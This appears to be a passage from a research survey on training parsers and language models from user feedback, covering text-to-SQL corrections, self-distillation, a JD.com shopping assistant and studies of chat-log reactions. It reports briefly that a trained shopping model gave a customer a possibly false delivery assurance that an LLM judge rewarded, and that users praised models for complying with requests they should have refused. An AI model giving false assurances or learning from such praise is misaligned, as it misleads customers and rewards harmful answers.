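Labutov and colleagues used 300 labelled questions and up to 1,700 others that had remarks but no gold parse. Crowd workers wrote 4,321 remarks on parses from an older system of a different design, so the method does not require the new parser to have made the mistakes itself. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with different question samples and tested the task parser on 1,285 new questions.

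The full method did best, and its lead grew with the number of remarks. A version trained only on which parse was wrong did slightly better than one without this information, and adding the content of the remarks brought a much larger gain. The remarks helped most on difficult questions, where users tended to correct several things at once. A parser that trained on its own best guesses, with no feedback, started to get worse once the unlabelled questions far outnumbered the labelled ones.

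### A language model as its own teacher

A modern language model does not need a separate feedback parser, because it can usually act on a remark as soon as the remark is in its input. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies with a full sentence and the user complains. Training then takes four steps:

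1. Add the complaint to the original request, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
2. Compute how probable each token of the original reply is under this longer prompt. The model does not write a new reply.
3. Compare these probabilities with those under the original prompt.
4. Change the weights so that the model's probabilities without the complaint move towards its probabilities with it.

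The model with the complaint in its prompt is the teacher and the same model without it is the student, so this is a form of self-distillation. The signal for token i of the reply y is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_w(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_w(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation so far and o is the user's follow-up. A token that is less likely in hindsight gets a negative value, and training makes it less likely in future.

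Suppose a language model wrote the film query and gave the word "Address" a probability of 0.7. With the user's remark in the prompt, that probability might fall to 0.01, which gives a signal of log(0.01/0.7) ≈ −4.2. The probabilities of the filter's tokens would barely change, so their signals would be close to zero. The user's one sentence therefore provides something like Lawrence and Riezler's token marks without anyone filling in a form.

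The full loss compares the student with the teacher over every possible next token, not only the ones in the reply:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(p_w(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, \bar{p}_w(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\Big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the student gives weight to tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely. The bar means that the teacher stays fixed during an update. In the film example, the teacher's probability has moved from "Address" to "Location_Name", so the loss also gives the student a destination for the probability it takes away. A log of rewards cannot do this without a separate reward predictor. (In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cheaper estimate from single sampled tokens, which leads to the same update on average.)

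They trained on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, which was filtered for signs that the user was reacting to the answer. The conversations contain about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. As a check, they also trained one model on 14,000 unfiltered conversations. The scores are percentages, and language models judged the open-ended tests.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After filtered data | After unfiltered data | Qwen3-4B before | After filtered data |
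|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most of the gains are small, but any gain is notable because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these conversations, and the method should ideally score replies from the model it is training. Kleine Buening and colleagues had no record of the older models' token probabilities, so they could not correct for the difference and accepted a biased version of the loss. This is another case in which a method worked despite the missing-propensity problem.

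The models could have improved just by imitating GPT-4. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the logged replies, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. In individual cases they examined, an unrelated follow-up, such as a sudden arithmetic question after a request for an email, produced signals close to zero. Shuffling the follow-ups between conversations, as Elgohary and colleagues did with the feedback in SPLASH, would test more directly how much the users' words contribute.

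A follow-up can be relevant without being a complaint. In another of their examples, the model writes a friendly email and the user then asks for a formal version. The informal words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" receive strongly negative signals, and the model becomes more formal in future work emails. That change is right if the user wanted a formal email from the start, but if the user wanted one of each, training has penalised a first draft that was fine.

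This sensitivity to style helps when the model serves one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the updated Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. However, the same model played the user and judged the summaries, so the test mainly measures how quickly the method picks up a consistent preference.

### Follow-ups and purchases at an online shop

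In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Their method, LOFA, combines two kinds of feedback from real customers' logs: what the customers bought and what they wrote next.

The researchers first took 7,001 sessions that ended in a purchase and trained Qwen3-8B to rank the purchased item near the top of its recommendations. If the item is at rank k in the top ten, the reward is 1/log₂(k + 1), so first place gets 1 and third place gets 0.5. A badly formatted response gets −1. For each session, the model writes five responses, and training favours those with above-average rewards. A purchase is more informative than a verdict on one output because it identifies an acceptable item, which can be used to score any number of new rankings. The purchase data is still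 likely to be biased towards the old assistant's choices, since customers tend to buy what they are shown.

The second stage uses 8,249 replies and the customers' reactions to them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, sorts each reaction into a category and writes a short explanation of what was wrong. In about two thirds of the reactions, the customer adds a requirement that the assistant could have inferred. The others are rejections without a reason, explicit criticisms and comparisons between products. The system discards reactions that change the topic.

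The teacher then receives the old reply, the customer's next message, the category and the explanation. The student, which sees none of these, writes a new reply â of N tokens, and the loss is the average divergence over those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{KL}\Big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid X_S, \hat{a}_{<j}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid X_T, \hat{a}_{<j})\Big)$$

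The student's input, X_S, is the context the assistant had when it first replied, and the teacher's input, X_T, adds the user's feedback. Because the student writes a new reply, training works on the current model's mistakes rather than an older model's. But the user never saw the new reply, so the method depends on the teacher applying feedback about the original reply to the new one.

The table shows how often the model ranked the purchased item first in 698 test sessions. It also shows how often DeepSeek-V3.2 judged that a new reply resolved the customer's problem in 812 test cases.

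| Training | Purchased item ranked first | Problem resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Copying good logged replies | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Follow-ups only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then follow-ups | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Feedback from purchases accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ranking, and feedback from follow-ups for nearly all of the improvement in replies.

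The gain in replies is about 45 more successes among the 812 cases, and it is uneven. Training on follow-ups alone raised the success rate from 46% to 53% where the customer had added a requirement. For explicit criticisms, the closest match to the corrections in SPLASH, the model trained this way resolved 34 of 65 cases, the same number as the untrained model. This may be because explicit criticisms made up only 8% of the training examples.

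Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one published example, a customer wants clothes that can arrive the same day, and the original assistant lists sets that will arrive the next day. The trained model recommends sets from some of the same brands and assures the customer that they qualify for express delivery. The judge counted this as resolved. The recommended sets may be different products from the ones listed earlier, but a judge that rewards a reply for addressing a concern can also reward a false assurance. The judge was also the same language model that wrote the explanations used in training.

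### What each method requires

The methods differ in what developers must record, what users must be able to see, and what the model must already be able to do.

| Method | Needed in the log | Shown to the user | Needed from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by propensities | Old system's probabilities, with some random choices | The output | Nothing special |
| Token-level rewards | Parse and marks | A readable statement for each part | Many parses that are at least partly right |
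| Two parsers | Rejected parse and remark | The parse in words | Some labelled examples to start from |
| Self-distillation | Conversation | The reply | Better answers after reading the follow-up |
| LOFA | Conversation and purchases | The reply | The same, plus another model to explain the feedback |

Logged probabilities are the least important of these. None of the experiments with parsers and language models above used them, even though they are the standard requirement.

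A text-to-SQL system trained by self-distillation would still have to give readable explanations of its queries, because users often cannot tell from a table that the query was wrong. Self-distillation appears to need no such explanations only because the users in those experiments could read the replies.

A model's ability to use hindsight limits self-distillation, because the teacher is only as good as the model's response to feedback. If a model ignores a remark, as the models in *Feedback Friction* often did, the teacher and the student are nearly identical and training does little. If it misunderstands the remark, training builds the misunderstanding into the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best with models that interpret follow-ups reliably, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced the underlying algorithm, also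 found that stronger models benefit more. Labutov and colleagues' design is less demanding, since 300 labelled questions were enough to get the feedback parser started.

Giving the teacher more information does not always improve its teaching. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) showed the teacher a complete successful run of a multi-step task, and the student could end up worse than before training because the teacher tended to copy the demonstration rather than make the right decision at the current step. Condensing the run into a short piece of advice for each step worked better. By the same logic, a remark like "I want the name of the locations" could help the teacher more than a full record of how someone else solved the problem.

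*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also turns feedback into short hints, but only when a judge model finds a real correction in the user's reply. Every other reply, such as "thanks, looks good", contributes a reward but no hint. When there are several possible hints, the system picks the one whose teacher's most likely next tokens best match the student's, because training becomes unstable when their predictions are far apart. In tests with simulated users, the agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions.

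These systems can update a model while people are using it. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes a coding assistant that learns from its users' interactions and gets new weights every five hours. The feedback is therefore always about a model only slightly older than the one being trained, which nearly removes the mismatch that counterfactual learning was designed to handle. But developers have little time to test each version, whereas Lawrence and colleagues chose to learn from logs partly because developers could test the new system before anyone used it.

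## Does learning from users match training on labelled data?

A fair comparison between learning from users and training on labelled data has to hold something equal, such as the number of questions, the money spent or the time people give. The text-to-SQL experiments use the same questions for both methods and compare how many labels each needs.

### Users who decide what an expert labels

Iyer and colleagues built their parser for academic papers without starting from any labelled questions. Their loop has four steps:

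1. Fill 22 general templates with the names of the database's tables and columns, paraphrase the resulting questions, and train a first parser on them.
2. Let the parser answer users' questions.
3. Add the queries that users approve to the training set, and pay a crowd worker who knows SQL to replace the ones they reject.
4. Retrain on everything and go back to step 2.

The templates produced 640 examples, and paraphrasing increased the total to 1,746. In each of three live stages, ten new users, all computer science students, asked at least ten questions each. The users judged that the parser answered 25% of questions correctly in the first stage, 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third. The correct queries were about equally complex in all three stages, so easier questions probably don't explain the improvement.

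Iyer and colleagues later combined these questions with others that crowd workers had labelled. They trained a parser on 600 of the 816 pairs in the usual supervised way, and it answered 67% of the other 216 correctly. This is close to the 63.5% but not directly comparable with it, because the two figures come from different questions and the 63.5% depends on users' judgments, some of which were wrong.

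If users judge accurately, the loop should match full labelling, because every question enters the training set with a query. The query comes from the parser if the user approved it and from an expert worker if not. User feedback therefore reduces the number of queries the worker writes, but does not replace the worker. If each live stage had exactly 100 questions, the worker would have written about 158 queries for 300 questions.

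In a simulation on GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about US geography, the saving depended on how often the parser was retrained. The researchers divided the 600 training questions into batches and retrained the parser after each batch. A program compared each result with the gold query's result, so the feedback was always accurate.

| Questions per batch | Share that needed a label | Labels for 600 questions |
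|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.2% | 421 |
| 100 | 60.4% | 362 |
| 50 | 54.3% | 326 |

The parser has seen only templates when it answers the first batch of questions. With batches of 50 instead of 150, it learns from real questions after the first 50, so it makes fewer mistakes for the worker to fix.

### Asking only about doubtful decisions

Yao and colleagues tried to do without the expert after release. Their parser builds a query one decision at a time and prompts the user only when it gives a decision a low probability. In one example, the right query counts the schools or clubs listed for the basketball player Jalen Rose. Building it takes five decisions: the column to return, the count, the column to filter on, the equals sign and the player's name. The parser gives high probabilities to the column to return and the count, but a low one to its choice of "School/Club Team" as the filter column.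 It prompts the user, who picks "Player", and then completes the query.

Learning from these exchanges works as follows:

1. Train a first parser on a small labelled set.
2. If the parser gives its next decision a probability of at least 0.95, accept that decision and store it as correct.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, then use and store the answer.
4. If the user rejects all the options, continue with the parser's next guess, but give it no weight in training.
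5. After every 1,000 questions, retrain on the original labels and all the stored decisions.

Unlike DAgger, this method does not ask about every decision, but the price is that the parser also trains on its confident mistakes.

Step 4 is necessary because an earlier mistake can leave the parser with no correct option. For example, if it has already chosen the wrong filter column, no value will make the filter correct. The researchers also tried training the parser to avoid the rejected decisions, but this disrupted its learning.

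The test used WikiSQL, a large dataset of mostly simple queries, and simulated users who had access to the gold parse. Every system received the same questions. By the end, the parser that learned from users matched the gold parse on 77.6% of queries if it had started with labels for 10% of the training data, and on 76.1% if it had started with labels for 5%. A parser trained on expert labels for all the questions reached 79.4%.

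The 10% run lost 1.8 points, but its users supplied less than a tenth as many annotations as full expert labelling required. For the Jalen Rose query, the user's answer counts as one annotation and an expert's query counts as five. Even with the labels used at the start included, the total is at most about a fifth of full labelling.

An idealised version of the parser, which always knew when it was wrong, matched training on full labels with 6% of the annotations. Most of the annotations in a full set of labels therefore cover decisions the parser would have got right anyway. Real parsers cannot identify these decisions as reliably. Yao and colleagues found that theirs tended to be overconfident and that more training data did not fix this.

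They also reran the loop from the academic database on WikiSQL. Its accuracy came close to that of full labelling, but experts still had to label many questions. When they removed the experts and kept only the queries that users approved, accuracy was lower than with questions about individual decisions, mainly because wrong queries that happened to return the right result entered the training set, even though the verdicts on the results were accurate.

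### The price of confident mistakes

The theoretical comparison uses the penalty J described earlier, which adds up the chance of a wrong decision at each of the T steps in a query. For a parser trained on full labels and for one that learns from users, respectively:

$$J_{\text{labels}} = T\varepsilon_N \qquad\qquad J_{\text{users}} \le T\left[\varepsilon_N + 2T\,\ell_{\max}\,\bar{e}\right] + O(1)$$

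Here ε_N is the error rate of the best available parser on the training data, ℓ_max is the largest loss on a single decision (at most 1), and ē is the chance that the parser is confident but wrong, averaged over training rounds. If ē is zero, the extra term disappears.

If ε_N = 0.01, ē = 0.001 and ℓ_max = 1, then for a query with 5 decisions, the penalty with full labels is 0.05 and the main part of the bound for learning from users is 0.10. For a query with 50 decisions, they are 0.5 and 5.5. The extra term grows with the square of the query's length, so a rate of confident mistakes that hardly matters for short queries could be serious for long ones. These are upper limits, though, and the proof has the same gap as DAgger's, because it assumes a convex loss function.

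Learning from users also saved annotations on Spider, whose queries are more complex, but it saved fewer, and the parser ended up performing well below one trained on full labels. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the queries and a weak starting parser, which they trained on 10% of only 7,377 examples. The idealised version avoided much of the loss. The main problem therefore seems to be detecting when to question the user, rather than a lack of information in users' answers.

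A current language model would start with much higher accuracy than these 2020 parsers, but the queries companies need are closer to Spider's than to WikiSQL's. The small loss on WikiSQL is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect.

### Right answers compared with right queries

If verdicts on results are not enough, a team could collect the correct results instead. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) describes a parser that answers questions from a knowledge base, a large structured store of facts. The parser's accuracy was five points higher when it was trained on annotators' full parses than when it was trained on correct answers alone. Earlier studies, which used small datasets, had not found such an advantage.

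A right answer is more informative than a verdict because a program can check any number of candidate queries against it. If training on right answers still falls short of training on full parses, training on a log of verdicts for the same questions is unlikely to match full parses.

Yih and colleagues also found that, with a suitable interface, collecting accurate parses from annotators cost no more than collecting answers. This weakens the argument that expert labels are too expensive, since some of the expense may come from poor annotation tools. Better tools do not help with questions that depend on what a particular user meant.

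### An agent that gets one evaluation per task

Agents that work with files and tools produce reports or spreadsheets, and few users would evaluate several versions of each. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied how much an agent can learn if the user evaluates only one attempt at each task. They used 1,800 research tasks, such as checking whether a paper's claims agreed with its code. A small Gemma model attempted the tasks. A larger one with a hidden list of marking criteria simulated the user and returned a score and a written comment.

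Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the score to make the agent's actions more or less likely in future. But with only one attempt, the agent may never come across a better approach. The paper's method therefore has the agent practise after the user has moved on:

1. Restore several copies of the files as they were before the task.
2. Have a model write new marking criteria from the task, the delivered work and the user's feedback.
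3. Let the agent make seven more attempts without seeing the feedback.
4. Have a frozen copy of the original model score each attempt against the new criteria.
5. Make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of the change for attempt k depends on

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where r_k is its score, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the seven scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a badly written criterion adds the same amount to every score, it does not affect which attempts the training favours.

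The table shows scores out of 100 on 200 new tasks.

| Training | User evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.30 |
| Reinforcement learning from single attempts | 1,800 | 36.95 |
| The same, with computing time matched to the new method | 1,800 | 38.40 |
| Extra attempts, with criteria written from the task alone | 0 | 37.39 |
| Extra attempts, with criteria informed by feedback | 500 | 34.55 |
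| Extra attempts, with criteria informed by feedback | 1,800 | 41.22 |

With 500 evaluations, the new method achieved about 85% of the improvement that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with 1,800. It needed fewer evaluations from users but more computation, because it made 3,500 extra attempts, or seven per task. The number of attempts also mattered, since with all 1,800 evaluations but only three extra attempts per task, the method scored 33.92, below ordinary reinforcement learning.

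Both methods learned from the same simulated user, so the experiment does not compare feedback with labelled data. Most of the improvement came from extra attempts without user feedback, which raised the score by 16.1 points. Feedback added another 3.8. A second full run with the tasks in a different order scored 40.66, so the gain from feedback is probably real.

In a separate check on 100 tasks, the seven attempts at each task averaged 29.9 points by the hidden criteria, and the best of the seven averaged 60.1. The attempt that the model rated highest averaged 50.2 points when the model's criteria drew on feedback and 44.1 when they did not. The agent could already produce much better work than it usually did, and the feedback helped identify that work.

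Tan and colleagues also tested what happened when the feedback was poor. These results are for agents trained on 320 tasks.

| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.23 |
| Score without a comment | 29.10 |
| Score with a comment that was misleading on 80% of tasks | 28.95 |

The main run, with accurate feedback, reached 32.56 after 300 tasks. Most of the feedback's value therefore seems to lie in the comments, and making most of them misleading removed nearly all of that value. Even so, the agent did no worse than it would have without feedback.

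This resilience has two likely causes. First, the scores remained accurate even when the comments did not, so the test does not cover users who misjudge the work itself. Second, the model that wrote the criteria could check comments against the task and its files. One comment asked for a report instead of a data file and gave a false percentage, and the model left both errors out of the criteria. But another comment reversed the order of a ranking, and the model copied the mistake into one of the criteria even though the task stated the right order.

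### Labelling by correction

A correction can also supply a complete label if the person fixes every error. In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) used this approach to build a grammatical parser for 160 inventories of goods from medieval Marseille. The inventories mix Latin with Occitan, the local language, and most of their entries have no verb. Such parsers are usually measured by labelled attachment, roughly the share of words that they link to the right word with the right grammatical relation. The best of five existing Latin parsers scored 62%.

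The project started with a parser trained on the works of Thomas Aquinas and related authors. It scored only 48% on labelled attachment, but it made the fewest errors in the word-level analysis, which had to be corrected before the grammatical links. In each of nine rounds, the current parser analysed about 200 randomly chosen sentences, Pizzorno corrected them, and a new parser was trained from scratch on all the sentences corrected so far.

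| Round | Minutes per sentence | Tokens with a corrected link or relation | Part-of-speech accuracy afterwards | Labelled attachment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 80.1% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 2.57 | 54.3% | 74.3% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 23.2% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 14.1% | 82.9% | 71.9% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 15.6% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 18.0% | 97.7% | 91.7% |

After 33.2 hours of correction, the parser was far better than any existing one on these Latin texts. It learned from 1,804 corrected sentences, while the parser it started from was trained on 26,977 sentences. For these texts, a small amount of relevant data was more useful than a large amount of other Latin.

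It is less clear how much time the corrections saved, because Pizzorno did not label a comparable set from scratch. Time per sentence fell by a factor of five, but the first batch had more long sentences, and time per token fell by a factor of about four. Between rounds 5 and 9, time per sentence fell by 41% even though the share of corrected tokens rose slightly, so practice probably explains part of the speedup.

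A company that released every new parser would also have given its users worse part-of-speech tagging for the first three rounds than the original parser provided. This was mainly because accuracy on prepositions fell from 98.1% to 3.7% by the second round, and it did not fully recover until the sixth. The corrected data included plenty of prepositions, and their labels were right. Pizzorno attributes the drop to training on so few sentences, most of them lists of objects, which led the parser to assign common function words to the wrong categories.

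Pizzorno is an expert in Latin and grammatical analysis and checked every token, which ordinary users would not do. The project is therefore good evidence for using a model to speed up expert labelling, but only indirect evidence about feedback from users.

### What the savings depend on

In a loop like that of Iyer and colleagues, a user checks every answer and an expert labels the wrong ones. Let p be the share of right answers and c the cost of a check, as a fraction of the cost of a label. The loop is cheaper than labelling every question if

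$$c + (1 - p) < 1, \quad\text{or simply}\quad c < p$$

At the first stage's accuracy of 25%, a check saves money only if it costs less than a quarter as much as a label. At the third stage's accuracy of 63.5%, a check can cost more than half as much as a label and still save money. A company might treat its users' checks as free, since users look at their results anyway. But a check could be expensive if users need to study an explanation of each query to judge it, and none of these text-to-SQL experiments measured that cost.

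Usable starting accuracy matters for learning as well as for the effort of correction, which is why Yao and colleagues had poor results when they started with only about 500 labelled examples. Pizzorno also considers a usable first model necessary, because correcting very poor output may take longer than starting from nothing.

Frequent redeployment brings improvements to users sooner, as the GeoQuery simulation shows. But frequent redeployment is safe only if developers test each version for regressions, since the medieval parser became much worse at prepositions while its labelled attachment improved.

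Corrections also save more labels when users keep asking similar questions. In the academic database, a simple method that reused the query of the most similar training question answered 52.75% of the test questions correctly. The parser answered 67% correctly, so little more than lookup was needed to achieve much of its accuracy. In the Marseille inventories, the ten most common sequences of parts of speech covered 44% of the sentences, so a correction to one entry often applied to many others.

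Even there, some corrections carried over much better than others. The parser learned grammatical constructions that recurred with different words, but learned little about unfamiliar vocabulary. After the first round, it assigned the wrong dictionary entry to 69 word forms, and 51 of those were still wrong at the end. The same may be true of database column names. Learning that "Location_Name" holds the name of a location would help with later questions about that column, but not with an obscure abbreviation in another table.

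Pizzorno suggests testing the approach on one batch of 200 sentences, which would take a few working days at most. A text-to-SQL team could do the same with its users' questions. If an expert corrected the parser's queries for half of the questions and wrote queries from scratch for the other half, the team would also learn how much time correction saves on its own data.

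## Are users' reactions in ordinary conversation a usable signal?

Users rarely press feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They showed what they thought of an answer more often in their next message. A language model rated the tone of these messages as positive or negative in about 8% of turns, and most of these were negative.

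The ratings matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. But even a correct reading of the tone shows only what the user thinks. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be happy with a subtly wrong answer, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand.

Reactions can also be nonverbal. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read chatbots' answers. When a model used these signals to predict people's preferences, its accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. Unlike some written messages, however, a wandering gaze does not show what the system should change.

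### Five kinds of reaction

The usual way to sort these messages comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They examined 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. After removing non-English and offensive conversations, they found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The table shows their five categories, with examples of what a user might write after the film query that returned addresses.

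| Category | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "List the location names that contain 'film'" | 37 |
| Complaint with a correction | "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations" | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for something the answer should have included | "What are these places called?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

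The first four are negative. Praise is rare, probably because, unlike a complaint, it can't get the user a better answer. But users who say nothing don't necessarily approve. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of negative feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a language model search the whole collection for feedback, and it flagged about 174,000 instances. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, only 43% of what the model flagged was feedback. They still used the results to train Mistral-7B on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 77% of comparisons.

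That result is weaker than it looks, because the original model had never been trained to chat. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on praised answers to the original's 78% of the time, but training on the same number of random conversations gave 75%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from training on conversations rather than from the users' praise.

### Praise for harmful answers

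Liu, Zhang and Choi make the strongest case against this kind of feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some came from LMSYS, where people were mostly testing chatbots, and others from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks. By their count, the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

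Detecting feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini, given instructions and worked examples, found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. A company that trained on the messages this detector flagged would miss most of its users' feedback and include many messages that contained none.

Requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic on average than other requests. When Liu and colleagues read these conversations, they found users praising a model for going along with something it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to continue. Training a model to repeat praised answers would therefore reward some harmful answers, as well as failed answers that users had thanked the model for out of politeness. But praise is not always a bad sign, since in WildChat the requests that led to it were also the best written.

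### Does criticism lead to better answers?

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on criticism, such as when a user asks for a plot and then adds, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write two replacements for the first answer. It wrote one from the request, the old answer and the criticism, and the other from the request alone.

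A reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, compared answers written with and without the user's criticism. On the LMSYS data, answers written with the criticism won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the criticism. So by the reward model's scores, using the criticism brought no average benefit, even when the criticism was part of the model's input.

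The researchers also trained two small models on 20,000 conversations for each method in the table. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results with WildChat data, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
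| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that had led to criticism | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten with the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the criticism gave the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did much worse than copying GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers, and Vicuna scored lower than it had at the start. With LMSYS data, the WildBench results were similar, and on MT-Bench the criticism helped only Vicuna.

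Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests explain the difference. WildBench users usually spell out what they want, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. This is plausible because they trained the model to give the rewritten answer to the original request, without seeing the criticism. If one user wanted more detail, the model learned to add detail for people who had not asked for any.

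### Answers with planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the scoring is at fault. To know for certain whether a revision was better, they planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. One of their examples is a command for clearing inactive accounts from a database:

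```sql
DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'
```

The faulty version stops after `users`, so it would delete every user. Human annotators checked a sample of 64 altered answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong.

Gemini also wrote feedback saying how to fix the error, in the style of a user typing in a hurry. Two models then revised each faulty answer twice, once given only the answer and an instruction to improve it, and once given the feedback as well. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of real criticism from chat logs. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem, as judged by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

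| Model revising the answer | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real criticism, no feedback | Real criticism, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

(Qwen's figures for planted errors come from the paper's text. Its detailed results give 49.2% and 80.8%, which is a slightly smaller gain.)

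The feedback helped the weaker model much more, because Gemini fixed most of the planted errors without any help. More detailed feedback also helped more. In a smaller test, Qwen fixed 59.5% of the errors when told only that something was wrong and 65.9% when told what the problem was. Compared with the detailed results, being told only that something was wrong therefore helped about a third as much as a full correction.

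### Judges that prefer the wrong answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer and chose the better one, this time without seeing the feedback. The next table covers only the pairs in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should always choose the revision made with feedback.

| Revisions by | Problem | Pairs | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer | Tie |
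|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could detect the planted errors. When it compared the original answers with faulty versions that differed only in the error, it chose correctly at least 96.6% of the time. Revisions, however, differ in many ways at once. Those made without feedback contained more style changes, while those made with feedback contained more changes to substance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that style often swayed the judge.

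They also found that models are worse at judging what they cannot do themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of those where it had needed the feedback. This is a problem for a company that uses an LLM judge to decide whether to release an update, because the judge is most likely to undervalue corrections that teach the model something it could not have worked out itself.

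### What remains in dispute

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini to filter the real criticism in this experiment, so it was not a typical sample. They had noticed that much of users' criticism was a matter of taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Gemini kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which was 47.9% of cases. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the decisions in a sample. Liu and colleagues did not filter their data in this way, so their rewritten answers also catered to individual tastes.

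The results on real criticism are also much less certain than those on planted errors. Nobody knew the right answer, so "fixed" meant only that the revision did what the user had asked, and a model that has read the request has an obvious advantage. Human annotators checked the automatic decisions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the human and the model agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.81 for the planted errors and 0.24 for the real criticism.

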